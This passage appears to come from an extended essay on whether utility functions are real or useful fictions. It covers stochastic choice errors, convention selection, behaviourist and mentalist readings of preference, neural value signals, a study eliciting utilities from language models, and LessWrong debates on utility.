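Monotonicity can also fail when the errors look fairly ordinary. Goeree and colleagues describe three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with normal errors whose variance is 10 for the first option and only 0.01 for the others. The player will choose the worst option about 26 percent of the time, rather than about half the time as they say, but monotonicity still fails because she will almost never choose the middle one. They knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

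Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare different games. They suggest assuming that the errors keep the same distribution when the payoffs change. An action must then become more common if its expected payoff rises while those of the other actions stay the same. The assumption also yields predictions when several payoffs change at once. Monica Capra and colleagues found in 1999 that a single distribution could account for how claims in the traveller's dilemma changed with the penalty. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected a fixed distribution in a formal test on auctions, and Colin Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across different games. Other researchers have reported that the best-fitting errors change with experience. A precision estimated in one game is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in another.

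### Mistakes that select a convention

When a group plays the same game for a long time, rare mistakes can determine which equilibrium it ends up in. In a 1993 model by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, people usually choose the best response to what the group is doing, but occasionally choose at random.

Suppose that hunting stag pays 4 if your partner joins in and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. Stag is better only if more than three quarters of the population hunts it. Stag hunters will therefore switch to hare after slightly more than a quarter of them err at once, but hare hunters will switch to stag only after more than three quarters err. As mistakes become rarer, the switch to stag becomes far less likely than the switch to hare, so the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted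 stag. Lawrence Blume showed in the same year that the logit rule selects the same kind of equilibrium in two-action games like this one.

The two kinds of mistake can lead to different outcomes in other games. Suppose three colleagues each use one of two messaging apps, A or B. Anyone with at least one colleague on A gets 1 more unit of utility from A than from B, but anyone whose colleagues are both on B gets 5 more units from B than from A. Now and then, one of the three, chosen at random, reconsiders which app to use. When all three are on A, two people have to switch by mistake before the third wants to switch, and each loses 1 unit by doing so. When all three are on B, one mistake is enough to make the others want to switch, but the person who makes it loses 5 units.

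If the players err 5 percent of the time, however much a mistake loses them, in the long run they are all on A 82 percent of the time and all on B 4 percent. Under the logit rule with λ = 1, they are all on B 89 percent of the time and all on A 4 percent. A constant error rate favours the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, while the logit rule favours the one where those mistakes lose the players more in total. If B's advantage falls from 5 to 0.5, nothing changes under the constant error rate, because no ranking has changed, but under the logit rule the players are now all on A about four and a half times as often as they are all on B.

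James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that if error rates can vary with what the group is currently doing, suitable rates can select any equilibrium in which the group would stay if nobody made mistakes. For example, suppose the colleagues usually err 5 percent of the time, but someone whose colleagues are both on B errs only once in 8,000 choices. They will then all be on B about 22 times as often as they are all on A, even if these error rates have nothing to do with utility. To predict which convention will last, an observer needs separate evidence about when people make mistakes.

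## Whether utility functions are useful fictions

The colleagues' utilities were given in the messaging-app example, but an observer of real people has to infer utilities from behaviour, and he can mean very different things by them. Suppose he assigns the commuter utilities of 3 for the train, 2 for the bus and 0 for walking. He may mean only that these numbers, together with the logit rule, summarise the choices she has already made. He may mean that she behaves as if she were trying to maximise this utility and sometimes failing, so the numbers will also fit choices he hasn't seen. Or he may mean that something inside her keeps track of how good each option is and helps cause her to take the train.

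The summary could fit last year's choices without helping to predict next year's. The as-if claim could be true of a commuter who learned her habits by trial and error and never weighs her options. If the claim is true of her but nothing inside her corresponds to the utility numbers, her utility function is a useful fiction.

### Behaviourist, as-if and mentalist readings

Behaviourists hold that utilities and preferences only redescribe choices. Guala's *Preferences* describes how Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to derive the theory of demand without mentioning either. He assumed only that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not at the same time select the second over the first. Historians disagree about how much of a behaviourist Samuelson was, but others have certainly held the view. The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the claim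 that someone chose an option because it had more utility. In his view, the observer gives the option a larger number because the person chose it.

In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. On this view, a random-ranking model and a random utility model that give the same choice probabilities for every menu differ only in notation.

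Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Evidence also grows over time. Physicists had a theory that committed them to the existence of the Higgs boson long before they detected it. Someone can therefore accept that choices are the only evidence about preferences and still believe that preferences are more than choices.

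Guala objects to behaviourism because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he prefers it, so the two make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. An observer could infer Tony's preference from his belief, or his belief from his preference, but Guala argues that a behaviourist has neither to start from. Leonard Savage's 1954 work weakens this argument by showing how to derive beliefs and utilities together from a rich enough set of bets. But the observer still has to assume that the bettor has the right beliefs about the terms of the bets.

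On the as-if reading, a utility function describes an agent's choices and leaves open what goes on inside the agent. Milton Friedman compared people who maximise expected utility to an expert billiard player who makes his shots as if he knew the relevant mathematics, although he may know none of it. Friedman thought that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, so it would not count against expected utility theory if people never calculated an average.

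Mentalists think that preferences are states of mind. For the philosopher Daniel Hausman, to prefer one option to another is to judge it better after taking everything relevant into account. Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from ordinary scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept the reality of whatever their best theories are committed to, unless they have separate reasons to doubt those theories. The best economic theories of choice are committed to something that plays the role of preferences or beliefs. Dietrich and List regard economics as a normal science, so they conclude that economists should accept that preferences and beliefs are real too.

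This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that utility differences are real. Hausman's judgements are comparisons, and a person could make all of them even if there were no fact about how much better one option is than another. Dietrich and List themselves say that a theory is committed to something only if it is present in every model of the theory. We can represent the commuter's preferences over gambles by averaging one set of numbers or by multiplying another, and the two methods rank the utility differences between her journeys differently. Only her ranking of gambles is common to both, so by this standard the theory is not committed to utility differences unless we have a reason to insist on averaging.

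There are separate reasons to doubt expected utility theory, such as the common ratio effect. The theory's main rivals also contain a utility function, so adopting one of them would not eliminate utility, though replacing the theory with a list of mental shortcuts might.

### Preferences as dispositions

Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He thinks that preferences are dispositions, like the solubility of salt. When we call salt soluble, we are saying what it will do in water, whatever the chemistry behind it. Similarly, when we say that someone has a preference, we are saying what they will do given their beliefs, and different processes can produce the same behaviour. In Guala's example, Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza because one once gave him food poisoning. He refuses the next one because of a gut feeling, another because he remembers being ill, and a third out of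 habit.

Some of the processes are not psychological. Economists attribute preferences to laboratory mice, whose willingness to work for different kinds of water fits a demand curve. They also attribute preferences to organisations. Guala describes a hiring committee whose three members rank the candidates Smith–Jones–Brown, Brown–Smith–Jones and Jones–Brown–Smith. By majority vote, the committee prefers Smith to Jones, Jones to Brown and Brown to Smith, although every member is consistent. The committee's preferences form a cycle because of its voting rules, whereas a person might choose in a cycle because she compares cars by counting the respects in which each is better.

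The disagreement with Dietrich and List is partly about words, because they count a state as mental if it plays the right role in producing behaviour. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims of this kind reduce to claims about how an agent is disposed to respond to its circumstances, which would bring mentalism close to Guala's view. Others still defend the older positions. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret preferences behaviourally. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference fail.

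The best reading may also depend on what the theory is for. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers a mentalist reading for describing how people choose but argues that we need a behaviourist one for saying how they should choose. These uses are worth separating because, if the commuter's satisfaction with a journey is a real quantity, she can ask why she should maximise its average instead of making sure that it never falls very low. That question doesn't arise if her utilities only represent preferences that satisfy the axioms, since the gamble with the highest average utility is then simply the one she prefers.

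Guala does not discuss utility differences, but his view allows for them, because dispositions can be stronger or weaker. One vase is more fragile than another if a lighter knock will break it. Similarly, the commuter might prefer the train to walking more strongly than she prefers it to the bus if it takes more haste or distraction to make her walk by mistake than to take the bus by mistake. This difference in strength would be a fact about her even if nothing inside her measured it.

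### The argument from error to realism

Patterns of error have been good evidence about hidden structure before. Dietrich and List mention Noam Chomsky's argument that children's grammatical mistakes do not look like random trial and error. Children hardly ever make certain mistakes that random trial and error would produce, which suggests that they have some inborn capacity for language. A realist about utility can argue in a similar way:

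- Agents make an error less often when it would lose them more utility.
- A ranking does not explain this, because it does not say how much an error loses.
- The best explanation is that something in the agent corresponds to the utility difference and affects its choice.

The first premise is roughly true. A smooth error curve is weak evidence if an observer has fitted the utilities to the same choices, since simulated coin tosses produce one too. But in the card experiment, utilities estimated from half of the rounds predicted the errors in the other half. Similar options, dominated gambles and shortcuts also change the error rate at a given utility difference. A realist can accept this, because the utility difference can be one cause of errors among several.

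The second premise is true of a single fixed ranking but not of the random-ranking model, which can produce the same frequencies. So the realist has to rely on the earlier reply that this model reproduces the pattern without explaining it.

The third premise is the weakest. Error rates that follow a quantity show that something in the agent responds to that quantity, but not that the agent contains a copy of it. The miss rate of Friedman's billiard player would fall smoothly as shots left more room for error, even if his misses came from an unsteady arm and no part of him measured that room. In the line experiment, too, errors followed the lengths on the screen, although people had only noisy impressions of those lengths.

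Even if there is a matching quantity in the agent, it may not be strength of preference. Suppose a large department picks three members at random to choose between two candidates by majority vote. If 60 percent of the department prefers Smith to Jones, the committee will choose Smith 65 percent of the time. If 80 percent prefers Brown to Green, the committee will choose Brown 90 percent of the time. The gap between these frequencies reflects a real difference in the number of supporters, though it can look like a stronger preference for Brown over Green. Each member may have nothing more than a ranking. If a person's choices come from competing habits or moods, her error rates could work the same way.

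Baccelli and Mongin go further and deny that choice frequencies are evidence of strength of preference at all. They use Savage's example of a boy who can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, or between the pony and a better bicycle, but takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. As with Tversky's trips to Paris and Rome, inferring strength of preference from choice frequencies would require two small differences to add up to a large one, which they cannot.

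They also find it strange to attribute finely graded strengths of preference to agents whose choices may not even reveal a stable ranking. This objection is less convincing. A kitchen scale that gives a slightly different reading each time can still show that one bag of flour is much heavier than another. The bicycle example is a problem for the simple error curve, but not for the moderate utility model.

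The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that something in agents varies with the utility differences observers attribute to them, at least within a single kind of task. We need evidence beyond error rates to determine whether it should be called utility.

### What would make utility more than a fiction

A utility function is useful, even as a fiction, if it is shorter than the facts it summarises and predicts new ones. It starts to look like more than a fiction if different ways of measuring utility give the same scale, and if changing the supposed quantity inside the agent changes its choices as the function predicts.

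A utility function can summarize many choice frequencies in a few numbers. A hundred options make 4,950 pairs, each with its own choice frequency. The logit rule replaces these frequencies with 99 numbers, once we set λ to 1 and the utility of one option to 0. The summary gets longer when a theorist adds corrections to fit the observed frequencies. If the moderate utility model needed a separate distance for every pair, the summary would be longer than the table of frequencies. It stays short only if the distances can be calculated from a few features of the options, such as their prices or probabilities.

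Utility functions can also predict new choices of the same kind, as they did in the card experiment. Predicting a different kind of choice is harder. More than half of the people Loomes and colleagues tested ranked two gambles in one order by sure sums and in the opposite order by matching chances, so a function fitted to one set of answers would have mispredicted the other. Someone who accepts only the as-if claim can use a separate function for each kind of question, but this makes the description longer, and it still can't predict answers to a new kind of question.

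### Agreement between scales

If utility is a real quantity, gambles, error rates and direct judgements should all measure the same thing. In 2007, Mohammed Abdellaoui, Carolina Barrios and Peter Wakker compared gambles with direct judgements of money, using a method that doesn't require knowing how people weigh chances. Suppose a gamble pays a larger prize with a fixed chance and a smaller prize otherwise. Suppose also that, for one person, raising the larger prize from $1,000 to $1,300 exactly makes up for cutting the smaller one from $200 to $100, and so does raising the larger prize from $1,300 to $1,700. The two increases must then be equal in utility, because the chances affect both comparisons in the same way.

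The researchers also asked people directly which increases in money would be equal improvements, without mentioning chances. If the same person says that going from $1,300 to about $1,700 is as big an improvement as going from $1,000 to $1,300, the two scales agree, and on the whole they did. When the researchers used expected utility theory to calculate utilities from other gambles, the results did not match, but the mismatch largely disappeared when they allowed for people's distorted weighting of chances.

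If the commuter says that the bus is halfway between the train and walking, for example, her judgement conflicts with the bus's utility of 0.7 under expected utility theory but almost exactly matches its utility of 0.49 under rank-dependent theory.

This is the best available reason to think that the curvature of utility is more than an attitude to risk, but it is limited to sums of money. People may also use the same rough sense of numbers to judge both gambles and improvements. The scales would then agree because both reflect how people perceive amounts, as Khaw and colleagues suggest for small gambles.

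Error rates fit in less neatly. Ian Krajbich and colleagues (2010) had people rate snack foods and then choose between pairs of them. The further apart two ratings were, the more reliably people chose the snack they had rated higher. The same was true in the card experiment, where the utilities came from gambles. But for two scales to agree cardinally, gaps that are equal on one must also be equal on the other, wherever on the scale they lie. Dominated gambles fail this test badly, because people almost never choose them, even when doing so would lose very little expected utility.

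### Value signals in the brain

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for utility in nerve cells. They let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices while recording from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. If a monkey offered one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B chose each equally often, they counted a drop of A as worth three drops of B. Some cells fired in line with the value of one of the juices offered, others with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and a third group according to which juice it chose. The cells' activity did not depend on which side a juice appeared on or which way the monkey had to look to choose it.

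These signals are what a mentalist would hope to find, since they put different goods on a common scale. The main objection is that the cells adjust to the range of values on offer, as Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009. Suppose a cell can add 20 spikes a second between the worst offer and the best. Each drop adds 10 spikes a second if the offers run from zero to two drops, but only 2 if they run from zero to ten. A difference of 10 spikes a second therefore means one drop in the first case and five in the second, so the firing rate alone does not measure utility on a fixed scale.

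Despite this objection, the signals could still be useful as measures, just as a thermometer with an adjustable scale still measures temperature for someone who knows the setting. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found in 2008 that a cell's response to one juice generally did not depend on which other juice was on offer. The scale therefore seems to adjust to the range of offers over a period, and not to each new menu. But if the noise in the cells stays the same while the range gets wider, an agent will confuse small differences more often, much as Wilcox's contextual utility predicts. The same utility difference would then produce different error rates on days with different ranges.

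A signal that tracks value might also be a by-product of choosing. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 2020 by passing electric currents through the same area. Weak currents acted as if they had raised the value of the juices on offer, and shifted the monkeys' choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. Stronger currents disrupted the signals and made choices more variable. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed quantity and the choices changed with it. The experiment shows that value signals help cause choices between a few juices, but not that the same cells put jobs, journeys and friendships on one scale, or that their signals would match a utility function derived from gambles.

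Researchers have asked the same question about language models. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models many pairs of written outcomes and asked which they preferred. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility and a variance. The fit was better for more capable models, whose utilities for gambles also came close to the averages that expected utility requires. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from activity inside the models. This is a kind of agreement between scales, but the models may not use that information when they choose. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that such results can depend on how researchers ask the question. GPT-4o had seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others, but it mostly gave a neutral answer when they allowed one. Some of its apparent preferences may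 therefore have come from the forced choice, and the same concern applies to Davidson and Marschak's docile students.

### What a utility function is a function of

Someone can believe that agents assign real values to things and still doubt that agents have utility functions. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Demski (2020) rejects a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent has a function that takes a complete physical description of the world and returns a number, which a computer could calculate to any precision.

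In his main example, a world is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the world's history day by day will find the press if there is one. Otherwise it will search forever, because the agent could still press the button on a later day. Reductive utility rules out these preferences, even though they are easy to understand.

Demski prefers a framework by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which the agent values events and does not need to evaluate whole worlds. The value of an event must be the average of the values of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the agent sees a 45 percent chance that it will press the button on the first day, a 45 percent chance that it will press it later and a 10 percent chance that it never will. Its situation is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1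 × 10 = 8. If the first day passes without a press, the chance of never pressing rises to 18 percent and the value falls to about 6.4. The agent can update these numbers without evaluating an infinite history. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, it will do so.

A reviewer on the forum agreed that defining preferences over physical descriptions is a problem, because an agent's physics may change. But the reviewer thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework only hinted at a solution, and doubted that anyone needs utilities that a computer cannot calculate. The framework does not always avoid uncomputability either. If a randomly chosen computer program determines when the agent presses the button, nobody can compute the probability that the agent will ever press it. In reply to another comment, Demski said he had combined three separate points and set up a false dichotomy to illustrate them.

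His strongest point, which does not depend on computability, is that he finds it hard to believe people have even an approximate utility function, but easier to believe they have expectations about particular events. This fits the evidence from monkeys and snack choices, where the subjects valued the options in front of them. Expectations are still numbers, so this view does not return us to ordinal utility, but it makes the numbers less definite. Bolker proved that, unless values are unbounded, the same preferences in this framework can generally be represented by numbers that differ by more than a choice of zero and unit. Some of these representations disagree about which of two differences in value is larger, so cardinal utility in the usual sense requires further assumptions.

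### Utility as a guide to one's own choices

*Against utility functions*, another LessWrong post, discusses their use in human ethics and calls them "at best, an occasionally useful metaphor". Its author worries about people who think they know their own utility function and do bizarre things because of it. One commenter replied that utility functions are more than a metaphor, because any consistent preferences that respect probability must have this structure. The author answered that the theorem behind this claim leaves out too much, since people don't know probabilities and utilities exactly, can't calculate them in time and don't plan their whole lives in advance.

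Another commenter pointed out that planning everything at the start is mathematically equivalent to deciding step by step. That is true, but complete plans quickly become very long. Suppose someone has to make ten yes-or-no decisions and learns one of two pieces of news after each. Her plan needs a separate instruction for every sequence of news she might have received before each decision, or 1,023 instructions in total. The equivalence therefore helps an observer represent her choices without helping her make them.

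The commenters also disagreed about what counts as inconsistent. A robot car that wants to drive as far as possible will want fuel when its tank is empty and not when it is full, which is consistent. A man who wants a relationship whenever he is single, and wants to be single whenever he is in a relationship, looks less consistent, but an observer could say that he values variety and give him a utility function that fits. One commenter suggested asking whether the man endorses his past choices, and whether the function would still hold in other situations. This is a sensible test, because an observer who can redescribe the options after every choice will always find a utility function that fits, but it will not predict anything.

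Some commenters argued that money pumps are a reason to be consistent. The author replied that people can refuse bets from strangers they don't trust, and that inconsistency can hedge against extremely bad decisions. Others answered that such bets arise in life without anyone proposing them, as when an anxious person spends effort going back and forth and ends up where she started. Consistency prevents that kind of waste but makes a mistake about one's own values more dangerous. An observer who assigns the commuter the wrong utilities will mispredict some of her journeys, but if she adopts those utilities herself and follows them without error, she will take the wrong journey every morning.
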